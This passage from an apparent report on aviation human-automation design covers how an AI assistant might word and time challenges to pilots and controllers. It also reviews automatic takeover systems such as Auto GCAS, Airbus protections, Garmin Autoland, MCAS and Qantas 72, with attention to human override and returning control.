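A minute after sending the clearance, the controller has not turned the crossing aircraft. Suppose three-quarters of controllers with such a plan would have acted on it by then. The chance that he has a plan is now 0.8 × 0.25 / (0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2), or 50 per cent. If the climb is still uncertain, the probability of a mistake has risen to 0.3 × 0.5, or 15 per cent, so the assistant should ask despite the emergency. If radar instead shows the airliner climbing steadily at 1,200 feet per minute, the problem has gone and the assistant should say nothing.

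IDA's rule would have kept the assistant silent throughout, because a controller who still meant to turn the crossing aircraft would have had good reason to issue the clearance. The result also depends heavily on the 80 per cent estimate. If the estimate were 90 per cent, the initial probability would be 3 per cent, and the assistant would not have asked at the start. The controller can remove that uncertainty by entering his plan in the system or answering the question.

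## Wording and displaying a challenge

An assistant that objects has to make its objection clear to people who are already talking, watching displays and handling controls. Airline crews have long worked on the same problem, because a first officer who notices a captain's error has to choose how bluntly to point it out.

### How first officers correct captains

Many first officers say too little. In a review of major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, the NTSB (1994) attributed 119 errors to first officers, and 54 of these (45 per cent) were failures to monitor or challenge. This is partly because first officers were the monitoring pilot in more than 80 per cent of the accidents. In ten of the accident sequences, the captain failed to go around, which is also the decision in the wet-runway case.

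Bienefeld and Grote (2012), in *Silence That May Kill*, surveyed 1,751 pilots and cabin crew about times when they had reason to speak up, and found that they had stayed silent half the time. Silence was most common among first officers and pursers (the heads of the cabin crew). The main reasons were fear of damaging a relationship, fear of punishment, and pressure to keep the operation moving. The figures depend on what people remembered and chose to admit, so "half" is only a rough estimate.

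To make speaking up easier, airlines teach it in graded steps. In one common sequence, PACE, the first officer begins with a probe ("Have you seen the wind?"), then gives an alert ("That tailwind makes this runway tight"). If the captain carries on, the first officer challenges the plan and proposes another, and in an emergency demands immediate action. "Challenge" in PACE refers only to the third step, a narrower meaning than it has for machines.

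Escalation does not always work. *CALLBACK*, from NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, published a first officer's account of an airliner that began rolling backward while a ground worker was still connected to it by a headset cable. The first officer looked directly at the captain and told him several times to stop, then said it was an emergency and they had to stop now, but the captain still did not respond.

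Fischer and Orasanu (1999), in *Cultural Diversity and Crew Communication*, studied how pilots word such corrections. They gave 157 male pilots from three US airlines written descriptions of eight incidents and asked what they would say to the other pilot. In one incident, the aircraft is heading for a storm 25 miles ahead. Captains mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right". First officers mostly hinted, mentioning the problem and leaving the captain to work out the action, as in "That return at 25 miles looks mean".

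Captains and first officers both became more direct as the risk rose. Commands made up 47 per cent of captains' requests in low-risk incidents and 63 per cent in high-risk ones. Crew obligation statements, such as "I think we need to deviate right about now", rose from 4 to 16 per cent of first officers' requests, but hints remained their most common choice even when the risk was high. The difference between ranks also appeared among 376 European pilots, though it was smaller, and among 31 women who flew in the United States.

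In the last of the four studies, 63 US pilots rated how effective each kind of message would be. Captains rated messages they believed came from first officers, and vice versa. Both groups rated crew obligation statements above commands, even at high risk. Pilots also rated messages that included a reason as more effective than those without one, and just as direct.

Captains rated first officers' hints above their commands too, but that is poor evidence for hinting. Fischer and Orasanu defined an effective message partly as one that kept a good atmosphere in the crew, so commands could lose points for rudeness. The raters had also just read a description of the danger, which a busy captain would not have, so they could easily tell what a hint referred to. On Air Florida Flight 90, the first officer said something was "not right", but the captain had to work out what was wrong and what to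 do, and he dismissed the remark. The ratings better support stating the action and the reason.

### Which reasons for mildness apply to a machine

An AI system has no career to protect and no fear of the captain, so it can give the same warning to a chief pilot and a new first officer, and name the necessary action at once. Designers who made it hint as first officers do would be copying a habit that is better explained by first officers' lower rank than by any safety benefit.

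A captain corrected over a loudspeaker in front of a colleague may defend the decision out of embarrassment. Fischer and Orasanu found that pilots rated hints as more effective for highly embarrassing mistakes than for minor ones. A machine can reduce embarrassment without hinting by describing the aircraft rather than the pilot. "Tailwind now ten knots" makes the same correction as "You used the wrong wind", but gives the pilot less reason to defend the decision.

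A speaker's status affects how competent listeners think the speaker is, even before they hear anything relevant, according to *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, a review and experiment summarised by the website Psych Safety.

In the central experiment in *Status and Cockpit Dynamics*, students rated hypothetical biographies, so the results may not apply to experienced crews. If they do, pilots will partly judge an assistant's warning by what they have already heard about the assistant.

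An AI system may be wrong, which is one good reason to word its challenges mildly. When a first officer hints, the captain cannot tell whether the first officer is unsure or just polite. Designers could remove that ambiguity by having the system ask a question when it is unsure and make a recommendation when it detects a likely error. Crews could learn this code in training, but it would fail if designers also softened some messages to be polite.

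Crew obligation statements, such as "We need to go around," pose a smaller problem. They appeal to a responsibility that both pilots share but a machine does not. The pilots in these studies rated only messages from other pilots, so their ratings don't show whether "we" would help or irritate when a machine uses it. The wording "Go around" avoids this uncertainty because it leaves out "we."

### Four parts and three wordings

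A full challenge has four parts: what the machine has observed, what will follow, what to do instead, and how much time remains. The observation gives people something to check. The consequence explains why it matters, the proposed action saves them from working one out, and the deadline helps them decide whether there is time to discuss it. A TCAS resolution advisory gives only the action, because pilots have learned the rest in training and procedure requires them to obey.

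The observation should be something the crew can verify, such as the wind shown on their own display. In *Human-AI Teaming*, Van Droogenbroeck, Rankova and colleagues (2025) review research on explanations and caution that a system's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision. A language model could give a plausible reason for a warning that had another cause, but the crew can check a wind reading regardless of what caused the warning.

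Suppose the assistant in the wet-runway case detects the problem 70 seconds before touchdown. On a normal approach at a ground speed of 150 knots, the aircraft descends about 13 feet per second, so it is roughly 930 feet above the runway. It will pass 500 feet about 32 seconds later. That height is a convenient deadline because many aircraft announce it aloud, though a go-around is still possible below it.

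The speaking times below assume 150 words a minute. The judging times are guesses that an airline would have to test in a simulator.

| Version | Wording | Time to speak | Time to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | "Tailwind now ten knots. Does your landing distance allow for it?" | 4 seconds | 20 to 40 seconds, to repeat the calculation with the new wind |
| Recommendation | "Tailwind ten knots. Runway two hundred metres too short. Go around by five hundred feet." | 6 seconds | 5 to 10 seconds, to check the wind and look for a reason to refuse |
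| Command | "Runway too short. Go around." | 2 seconds | 2 to 3 seconds, if procedure requires the crew to comply |

The question is quicker to say than the recommendation but takes much longer to deal with, because the crew has to do the calculation. In total it takes 24 to 44 seconds, and the crew has only 32 before the deadline. Five minutes earlier, the question would be the best of the three, because the crew's calculation would be an independent check on the machine's.

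A machine therefore shouldn't always start with the lowest step of a graded sequence. With 32 seconds left, it could give the recommendation and, if nobody responded, the command. Together these take 15 to 21 seconds. Each step should also add something new, such as a deadline or a clear action, because a captain who has dismissed a message once may dismiss it again.

Small changes in wording and delivery affect these times. International guidance limits radio speech to 100 words a minute, and at that pace the recommendation would take nine seconds. "Two hundred metres" also implies more precision than an estimate of tyre grip can support. Saying "may be too short" would be more honest, but the crew would then have to consider the uncertainty as well. The range of possible distances is better shown on a display, where the monitoring pilot can read it if there is time.

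### How much explanation helps

The European project ARTIMATION tested whether controllers benefit from more explanation than this. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control*, by Hurter, Degas and colleagues, describes a study with 21 participants. The abstract lists 10 experts and 11 students, but the method section lists 11 experts and 10 students. Most of the experts were instructors, and the rest were former controllers who had moved into research or training.

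The solutions came from a genetic algorithm, which generates many sets of flight paths, then repeatedly keeps mostly the best and varies them. It searched for solutions that removed the conflict with short routes and few turns. Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the solution for 30 to 60 seconds on one of three displays, and then drew the solution they wanted.

The simplest display showed the new paths and the instructions to give, in order. A heat map added green areas where each aircraft could safely fly and red areas where it would meet another aircraft. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with an alternative and the last solution that would work if the controller delayed.

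Participants understood the plain display better than the storyboard and found it more acceptable than either the storyboard or the heat map. All 11 experts preferred it in the debriefing, mainly because it let them decide faster. Six of the ten students would have chosen it for future use, while three chose the heat map. Trust did not differ significantly between the displays.

The richer displays did not seem to improve participants' understanding of why the algorithm had chosen a solution. When the conflict was easy, participants rated their understanding on a five-point scale at 4.3 with the plain display, 4.3 with the heat map and 4.2 with the storyboard. When the conflict was hard, the average rating was 3.4 with all three displays. Nearly all the averages in these tables are multiples of one ninth, so they may cover only nine people.

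Some participants, mostly students, said seeing a different solution made them doubt their own. A challenge is meant to cause such doubt when the person is wrong, but a controller who is right loses time over it. Experts worried about losing track of their traffic while they worked out what the machine's solution was meant to do. They also tended to treat their own solution as the standard the machine's had to beat, while students gave the two equal weight. Participants saw more use for the richer displays in training and debriefing, where nobody has to act within seconds.

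The result fits MAHALO, in which greater transparency had no significant overall effect, and the experiments that Van Droogenbroeck and colleagues review. In two of those experiments, adding the reasoning and then the predicted outcome to a system's messages did not necessarily improve results. In another, people found the simplest explanations the clearest. For an urgent challenge, one reason that the pilot or controller can check is probably enough, with more detail available on request.

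Tests with airline pilots may soon add to this evidence. The German Aerospace Centre tried an assistant called AIR-DA with 21 commercial pilots between 29 September and 30 October 2025, as part of a European project named JARVIS. According to CORDIS's *Testing a new digital assistant for pilots*, each pilot completed three flight situations in a simulator, once with the assistant and once without. The assistant followed radio exchanges and helped with clearances during taxi and take-off, supported decisions in cruise, and later helped prepare the landing.

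The researchers wanted to learn, among other things, how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it. They tracked the pilots' eye movements and recorded their decisions, workload and opinions. The team was still evaluating the data when CORDIS described the trial, so its account contains no results. A comparison with and without the assistant can show whether it helps overall, but it will show little about challenges unless the researchers also analyze separately the moments when pilot and assistant disagreed.

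### Support before the decision

Pilots might disagree with a machine less often if it helped them earlier. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an airport when they could not continue to their destination. Each flew alone in a desktop simulator with one of four versions of a support tool. The first recommended up to three airports once an emergency began. The second gave continuous support, marking possible problems at nearby airports throughout the flight without recommending an airport. The third combined the two, and the fourth only listed the facts.

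In the most revealing scenario, Hamburg airport had closed and the tool recommended Hanover. Hanover was filling up with other diverted flights, but the tool had no traffic data. Six of the eight pilots who had only recommendations chose Hanover without considering the traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only facts. Four of eight with continuous support did the same, as did three of eight with both kinds of support. Only the group with recommendations alone differed significantly from the group with facts alone, but the groups were so small that the others may differ too.

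Continuous support also influenced pilots, since a highlight can act as an implicit recommendation. The tool marked slightly wet runways in red, and some pilots leaned towards Hanover for that reason even though they considered the wet runways safe.

Recommendations alone did not save time compared with continuous support, because pilots had to check them. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both kinds of support decided about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone, though the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Many had already picked out an airport, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan.

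In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the tool's main value was a quick overview of information they would otherwise have to collect from several places. Some wanted to reach a decision before seeing any recommendation. One compared this with a captain who keeps his preference to himself so that the first officer can think independently. But 17 pilots found recommendations useful or suggested adding them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful.

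Early support could prevent some late disagreements in the wet-runway case. Suppose the runway allows for 10 per cent more braking distance than the aircraft needs with no wind. Because braking distance grows with the square of ground speed, an aircraft that touches down at an airspeed of 140 knots uses up that margin when

(140 + *w*)² / 140² = 1.10,

which gives a tailwind *w* of about 7 knots. If the assistant showed this limit before the descent, the crew could agree to go around if the tailwind exceeded it. The late challenge would then need only five words: "Tailwind ten, your limit seven." The crew would have little to judge, since the machine would be reminding them of their own decision. They would also have less reason to defend the landing than if they had committed to it before hearing any objection, as the veterinary radiologists did.

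The benefit depends on preparing for the right problem. Zhang and colleagues found that pilots' preparation helped less after an engine failure, because the aircraft's position had changed during the several minutes they spent handling it. It also helped less when Hamburg closed, because most pilots had prepared for an urgent landing. Early support cannot remove disagreements about a sudden change in the wind, or about something that neither the crew nor the system has accounted for. Showing information early but withholding the recommendation until the crew has chosen would preserve a second check, but some disagreements would come late.

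The study is also limited because 30 of its 32 participants were first officers, none had a colleague to consult, and the recommendations came from a hand-tuned scoring formula instead of a learned model. One pilot came close to being challenged by the tool when he changed its criteria to make it favour the airport he wanted and failed. He then reconsidered his choice.

### Speech, text and graphics under stress

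A challenge may arrive just after something has frightened the crew. Chen, Landman and colleagues put 26 professional pilots through eight scenarios in a moving simulator of a light twin-engine aircraft (*Relationships Between Pilots' Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, 2026). They distinguish startle, a rapid stress response to a sudden threat, from surprise, which occurs when something doesn't match what a person expected. During each scenario, a voice read out numbers every two and a half seconds, and the pilot clicked a button once for odd numbers and twice for even ones.

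The pilots responded 49 milliseconds more slowly for each extra point on a five-point startle scale. Surprise had no significant effect on response time, and neither startle nor surprise was significantly related to accuracy. Even the difference between the lowest and highest startle ratings, about a fifth of a second, hardly matters to someone with half a minute to decide.

Having to fly the aircraft through a problem had a much larger effect. After an engine failure, pilots responded 0.46 seconds more slowly than in a test on the runway, and their accuracy fell by 30 percentage points. A lightning strike startled them more but needed no action, and they responded about as fast as on a normal take-off. A false stall warning also needed no action, but it slowed them by 0.29 seconds, possibly because the alarm kept sounding.

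If pilots mishandle three in ten single digits while controlling a damaged aircraft, they may also miss words in a spoken challenge. "Go around" is therefore safer than "Do not land", which becomes dangerous if the pilot misses "not". The assistant should also avoid speaking over another alarm where it can. But recognising numbers is much simpler than judging an objection, and each pilot flew alone, so the experiment cannot show how often a two-person crew would miss a spoken challenge.

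An assistant could also try to calm the pilot. *FOCUS* (Duchevet, Vo and colleagues, 2024) describes one designed for single-pilot flights. It slowly brightens and dims the cockpit lighting to set a breathing pace, and draws attention to information the pilot may have overlooked. Five pilots tried it in an Airbus A320 simulator and considered it a valuable addition. Their opinions are encouraging, but they cannot show that the assistant helps pilots recover or make better decisions. The assistant would also have to hold off on breathing exercises in the last minute before landing.

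None of these experiments compared speech, text and graphics on the same task under the same load, so the choice has to rest on how people take in each one. Both pilots can hear speech, even when looking outside, but it competes with the radio and is gone once spoken. Text stays on the display and makes no noise, though somebody has to look at it. Graphics can quickly show where two aircraft will meet, but the ARTIMATION participants complained that the heat map covered important information on the radar.

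In the wet-runway case, the assistant could speak the recommendation once and leave a line of text showing the wind, the distance needed and the distance available. The captain could keep looking at the runway while the first officer checked the figures.

The controller in the climb-clearance case is already looking at a screen and may be talking to another crew, so a silent graphic is a better first alert. It could be a line between the two aircraft, labelled with how close they will pass and how soon. The display could hide the proposed climb to 34,000 feet until the controller selects the label, because a controller who already plans to turn the crossing aircraft doesn't need it. If the controller sends the clearance anyway and the predicted gap keeps shrinking, the system could give a short spoken message once the radio is free.

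## Taking over control and giving it back

Even a well-worded challenge can fail if the pilot is unconscious, misses the message, or rejects it with too little time left for a second attempt. Designers have to decide whether the machine should then act by itself. Aircraft already carry several systems that do, all of them rule-based. Some have saved unconscious pilots, and others have injured or killed people on flights that had been in no danger.

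A full takeover has seven steps. The machine detects a danger, warns the crew and waits as long as it safely can. If nobody acts, it intervenes, shows the crew what it is doing and lets them override it. Once the danger has passed, it returns control. Some systems leave out a step for good reason, such as having no time to warn anyone.

### A fighter that pulls up by itself

Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they have blacked out in a hard turn, become disoriented or been concentrating on a target. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes, in which nothing is wrong with the aircraft. Since a warning can't help an unconscious pilot, the US Air Force began fitting F-16s with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in 2014. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital terrain map. If a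 crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level, pulls up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and then returns control to the pilot.

Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists the three requirements for the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots can switch the system off, and then it protects nobody. Operators often ignore or disable terrain warnings that go off too easily, according to *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), an FAA-sponsored study of a version for light aircraft.

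To find out how late the system could act, test pilots flew towards terrain and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) explain in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* that this set a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots would no longer consider a recovery premature and the last moment when a full-strength recovery would just clear the ground. A test pilot told Aviation Today (2018) that testing pointed to about 1.5 seconds, and that a conscious pilot who had his bearings would have reacted by then. The delay therefore also works as a check on the pilot, because if he hasn't reacted by then, that is evidence that he needs help.

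In 2016 a student pilot blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. According to Fighter Sweep, his F-16 passed 10,800 feet in a 55-degree dive while his instructor called on him to recover. Less than two seconds later it was at 8,760 feet and 652 knots, and Auto GCAS began to pull up. Airman Magazine reports that the jet descended below 4,400 feet, so it lost more than 4,000 feet during the recovery.

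Pilots wanted final authority over their aircraft, and the early test programme let them override the recovery at any time. NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)* quotes Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, explaining that the team changed this because an override of just 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The student, falling at more than 1,000 feet per second, would have lost at least 300 feet in that time. The team locked out the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery. The pilot could still pull harder, and could cancel the recovery with a paddle switch or a 19-pound push on the stick. This makes it hard for a confused pilot to spoil a recovery by accident, but still lets a pilot who knows the recovery is wrong stop it with one action.

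Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both counts come from the system's developers, but a save is hard to dispute when the pilot was unconscious. The evidence that the system does no harm is also good. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in testing without a failure. By the statistical rule of three, that record is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3/1,670, or about one in 560.

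Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots about why they trusted Auto GCAS. The most important reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work, and they recognised its recovery manoeuvre from their training. Two chevrons on the head-up display moved closer together as a recovery approached, so the pilots could anticipate it. The researchers worried that pilots might use the chevrons to fly closer to the ground, or come to assume that the system would always save them.

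Test pilots know a new system far better than its ordinary users do, so the Air Force also studied operational squadrons. Slides published by the National Academies describe interviews and surveys of about 500 F-16 pilots between 2015 and 2018. Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) covered the first year in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They asked pilots how their opinions had formed, what stories they had heard about the system and whether it had changed the way they flew. The last question matters most for safety, because pilots could cancel out some of the system's benefit by taking more risks.

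An automatic recovery system on an airliner would have to act earlier than the F-16's, when more pilots are still about to respond. The F-16's 5-g pull-up works very late, but certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. LeClair and colleagues suggest that a gentler recovery may be enough if the system can choose between several escape paths. Their experimental version caused few unnecessary activations in 53 flights, but in other tests a light-aircraft version intervened unnecessarily on more than 30 per cent of flights, especially near airports. LeClair and colleagues favour suppressing activations during take-off and landing, which would prevent the most dangerous errors but also remove protection where aircraft are closest to the ground.

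### Flying the advisory and limiting the stick

Airbus has automated the response to a TCAS resolution advisory (RA). A traffic advisory arms the function, and if an RA follows, the autopilot flies the climb or descent. After the "Clear of conflict" announcement, the autopilot returns the aircraft to its selected altitude. The pilot can disconnect the autopilot at any time. If the autopilot was already off, the function doesn't take control and only guides the pilot's hand-flying.

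According to a 2015 Wall Street Journal article, reproduced in 50SkyShades' *Risks From In-Flight Pilot Error Persist*, Airbus fitted the function to the A380 and A350 partly because it feared that pilots would respond too slowly or wrongly. In about 800 European RAs the previous year, a quarter of crews responded incorrectly, and the share rose to 36 per cent for follow-up instructions. Airbus cites a later EUROCONTROL study to make the same case. These figures don't measure how much better the autopilot does.

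This takeover raises few questions of authority because the autopilot only carries out an instruction that the crew must obey anyway. If a machine-learning assistant flew a go-around based on its own estimate of tyre grip, no rule would already require the crew to go around.

Flight envelope protection is designed to keep an aircraft within the range of speeds, angles and loads at which it can fly safely. Besides the bank limit, an Airbus fly-by-wire airliner normally has hard limits on pitch, load and angle of attack, which is the angle at which the wing meets the air. Boeing's 777 instead makes the controls heavier as the aircraft nears a limit, but a pilot who uses enough force can exceed it.

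The NTSB found that the Airbus A320's flight protections let the captain of US Airways Flight 1549 pull the stick fully back without risking a stall when he ditched in the Hudson River in 2009. It found that they also weakened his attempt to raise the nose just before the aircraft hit the water. A hard limit is most useful when a frightened pilot would otherwise pull too far, but it also stops a pilot who has a good reason to exceed it.

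### A landing that nobody cancelled

Garmin's Autoland chooses an airport, flies there, makes radio calls along the way, and lands and stops the aircraft. McMillin reported in *Super King Air 200 Deploys Garmin Autoland During Depressurization* (2025) that it was first used in an emergency on 20 December 2025, when a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure after leaving Aspen, Colorado. Autoland engaged and landed the aircraft near Denver.

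AVweb at first reported that the pilot was incapacitated, as the aircraft's automated radio calls had announced. But the operator said that both pilots stayed conscious and capable throughout, according to Aviation A2Z's *Garmin Autoland Lands Plane But Pilots Were Not Incapacitated* (2025). heise online's *Garmin Autoland lands King Air autonomously in emergency for the first time* reports that they put on oxygen masks and decided to leave the system engaged. The operator attributed this decision to cloud, icing, mountains and the system's all-or-nothing design, which did not let the crew keep part of its help and fly the rest themselves.

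After Autoland took control, the pilots could have overridden it but chose not to, so in effect they delegated the landing to it. The case is good evidence that Autoland can land an aircraft in a real emergency, but almost none about how it handles a crew that disagrees with it.

It also exposed a fault in the system's radio calls, which gave a wrong diagnosis of the pilots. The pilot had lost communication with controllers, according to an FAA statement quoted in ABC News' *Small plane lands itself safely with Autoland system in 1st use* (2025), so nobody could easily correct the mistake. A call that reported only the loss of cabin pressure and the automatic landing would have given controllers the information they needed without claiming more than the system could detect.

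### When the takeover is the danger

The Boeing 737 MAX had a system called MCAS, which moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large adjustable surface on the tail, to push the nose down when the angle of attack became too high. On 29 October 2018 the left angle-of-attack sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only that sensor, so it repeatedly lowered the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019 a false reading set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, which crashed, killing 157 people.

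According to the 2019 report on Lion Air by Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee, the captain could stop MCAS with the electric trim switches on his control column, but it could start again five seconds after he released them. He countered it more than 20 times before handing over to the first officer, who did not trim back as firmly. A pair of cut-out switches would have stopped MCAS permanently, and the crew of the aircraft's previous flight had used them. But Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals, and the crew had no alert that it was operating. The NTSB added that Boeing's simulator tests had not reproduced the other alarms a failed sensor would set off, so they overstated how quickly pilots would respond.

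The design requirement from MCAS is that a human override must end a takeover, not just pause it. The system should take control again only if the crew re-engages it or an independent source confirms the danger. Boeing's redesign follows this closely. MCAS now compares two sensors, acts once for each high reading, and never moves the stabiliser further than the pilot can counter with the control column.

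The pilots of Qantas Flight 72 had no time to override the flight computers. On 7 October 2008 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes, including angles of attack of about 50 degrees. The flight computers pitched the nose down. The captain pulled back on his sidestick, at first without effect. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (2011) found that the nose-down command lasted less than two seconds, but the sudden movement threw almost everyone not strapped in against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

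Unlike MCAS, the A330's flight computers compared several sensors. When a reading jumped, the computers ignored it and used the last good value for 1.2 seconds, then accepted new data. A second spike exactly as this period ended could get through. The bureau knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on aircraft with the same design, so ordinary testing would have been very unlikely to find the fault.

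Qantas 72 shows that when a mistaken takeover can injure people within two seconds, the system must check that its data are credible before it acts. An aircraft in steady cruise cannot reach an angle of attack of 50 degrees and return within a second, so a check for physically impossible changes would have rejected the spike regardless of its timing. Comparing sensors is not always enough. In November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on a Lufthansa A321 froze at similar values after take-off from Bilbao. The computers rejected the third sensor, which was correct, and the aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the crew regained control.

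LeClair and colleagues argue that a ground-collision system need not be perfect, as long as it prevents more crashes than it causes. If 100 aircraft would crash without it, and it saved 90 but caused two other crashes, the total would fall to 12. They limit this reasoning to systems that act when a crash is already likely. MCAS and the A330's protections both intervened in flights that were not in such danger, so almost any error made things worse.

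A machine can also stop protecting people without telling them. Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues, in *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews*, had 28 people who were not pilots work with an automated pilot on a simulated search for enemy ships. One version changed course by itself to stay outside each ship's weapons range. It used a "control barrier function" *h*, which is positive outside the danger zone and zero at its edge, and allowed only manoeuvres for which

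*dh*/*dt* ≥ −α(*h*).

Suppose *h* is the distance to the edge and α(*h*) is a tenth of that distance per second. The aircraft may approach at up to 100 metres per second when it is 1,000 metres from the edge, but only at up to 10 metres per second when it is 100 metres away. To intervene as little as possible, the program picks the manoeuvre closest to the original plan among those that pass.

This usually reduced damage to the aircraft. But when several ships' zones overlapped, sometimes no manoeuvre satisfied every condition. The program then gave no warning, and the aircraft flew on into the danger zone unless the participant rerouted it, which some failed to do. Participants who had seen such a failure said they trusted the system less. In the busier scenarios, 44 per cent answered a question about the situation correctly with this version, against 70 per cent with a simpler version,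 but the questions differed, so the comparison is weak. The need for a warning is clearer, because people who have handed over a task must know at once when the machine can no longer do it.

The systems differ most in how they accept an override and return control:

| System | When it acts | What the crew is shown | How the crew overrides it | How control returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 Auto GCAS | About 1.5 seconds before a recovery would be too late | Two chevrons that move together | Paddle switch or a hard push on the stick | Immediately, once the path is clear |
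| Airbus automatic RA | When the RA begins | A traffic advisory, then the RA | Disconnect the autopilot | The autopilot resumes normal flight |
| Airbus envelope protection | When the aircraft reaches a limit | Limits marked on the displays | Not possible with the sidestick | When the aircraft is back inside the limits |
| Garmin Autoland | When someone presses a button, or automatically in some emergencies | Screen messages and speech | Disconnect the autopilot | After landing, unless a pilot cancels |
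| MCAS before its redesign | When one sensor read too high | No dedicated alert | Trim switches paused it, and cut-out switches stopped it | It could restart after five seconds |

### The last moment for asking

Auto GCAS leaves no time for discussion, while the wet-runway assistant has more than a minute. For cases between these two, designers need to work out whether there is time for the system to check with a human before it acts.

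Suppose two airliners are level at the same height and 25 seconds from collision. The machine takes two seconds to confirm the danger from successive readings, which leaves 23. It then speaks for *S* seconds, the pilot takes *R* seconds to respond, and the manoeuvre needs *M* seconds to create enough separation. The machine must begin speaking at least

*S* + *R* + *M*

seconds before impact, and asking is possible only if that total is 23 or less.

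A short command such as "Climb, climb" takes about two seconds. For *R*, LeClair and colleagues give the five seconds that US guidance allows for a first RA. ICAO allows 2.5 seconds for a follow-up instruction. According to the Wall Street Journal article, the vertical gap to aim for is at least 300 feet. ICAO assumes that an aircraft accelerates upward at a quarter of a g until it is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft gains about 39 feet in the first 3.1 seconds and 25 feet per second after that, so it needs 13.6 seconds to climb 300 feet. If the other aircraft descends at the same time, each has to cover only 150 feet, which takes 7.6 seconds.

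| Pilot's response time | Latest moment to start speaking, if one aircraft manoeuvres | Latest moment, if both manoeuvre |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 18.1 seconds before impact | 12.1 seconds before impact |
| 5 seconds | 20.6 seconds | 14.6 seconds |
| 10 seconds | 25.6 seconds (too late to ask) | 19.6 seconds |
| 15 seconds | 30.6 seconds (too late to ask) | 24.6 seconds (too late to ask) |

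If only one aircraft manoeuvres, the system can recommend the manoeuvre instead of taking control, as long as the pilot responds within 7.4 seconds. A six-second recommendation that includes a reason would leave the pilot 3.4 seconds, less than the guidance allows for a simple resolution advisory (RA). Coordinating with the other aircraft gives the pilot six more seconds, which is more than any change of wording could save.

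The same calculation gives the latest time a takeover can begin. If nobody has responded by 13.6 seconds before impact, or 7.6 seconds with a coordinated manoeuvre, the system must act then or the aircraft will pass too close together. A stronger manoeuvre would let it wait longer, which is why a takeover can be left until the last moment in an F-16 but not in an airliner.

For light aircraft near terrain, LeClair and colleagues measure the time left before a recovery must begin. US Air Force flight testers consider more than eight seconds routine and less than 2.5 high risk, and below 1.5 they require a well-tested, trusted automatic recovery system. Those limits are for alert professionals who planned the dive. For an unaware and disoriented civilian pilot, limited flight tests suggested that a takeover with four to ten seconds left would be acceptable. A two-second command and a five-second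 response would fit within ten seconds, with three to spare, but not within four, so with four seconds left the system would have to act without waiting for a response.

The designer should choose a response time that nearly all pilots can meet in a simulator, including those surprised in the middle of another task. An average would be misleading, because if half of all pilots respond within five seconds, a five-second limit is too short for the other half. The designer should then check that the machine can still complete the manoeuvre if nobody responds.

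### Taking work from a controller

Controllers do not fly aircraft, so a machine could take over from them in several ways. The mildest is to withhold a clearance. In the climb-clearance case, the machine could hold a typed message until the controller confirms it. The controller can override the hold with a single click, and no aircraft has acted on the message yet. But holding a clearance can also be dangerous, such as when a crew is waiting for permission to turn away from a storm, so the controller needs to see immediately that the message has not been sent.

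Issuing a clearance is much harder to undo, because the crew will begin to follow it within seconds. The controller may also be speaking to the same aircraft at that moment, and at Überlingen instructions from two sources led to a collision. The machine could instead display a proposed clearance with a countdown and send it only if the controller neither cancels it nor acts before the countdown ends. Even this would be hard to justify in most conflicts. In the climb-clearance case, the machine has four minutes to query the controller, and TCAS covers the last half-minute. A machine that instructs crews would be useful mainly between those two periods, and only if the controller had stopped responding.

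Researchers have studied task shifting more than other ways of transferring control. In adaptive automation, a system estimates a person's workload, takes over some tasks when it is too high, and returns them when it falls. The European project CODA aimed to build such a system for air traffic controllers. The SESAR Joint Undertaking describes a system that forecasts traffic, assesses the controller's stress and attention, and predicts whether the controller could handle the coming workload. It could then raise the level of automation, switch on extra AI tools or request a sector split.

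In *Controller Adaptive Digital Assistant (CODA)*, Marsman, Lingam and colleagues drew up fourteen strategies for such changes from earlier research and interviews with operational experts. In *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026) specify one that delegates only non-critical support tasks. The restriction is sensible because the system would then do little harm if it misread a controller's stress. But the strategy therefore provides little evidence on whether a machine could safely take over separation. Bonelli (2025) reports in *Human-Machine Performance Envelope* that the project was at technology readiness level 2, the second of nine steps from basic research to proven use, and was due to end in February 2026.

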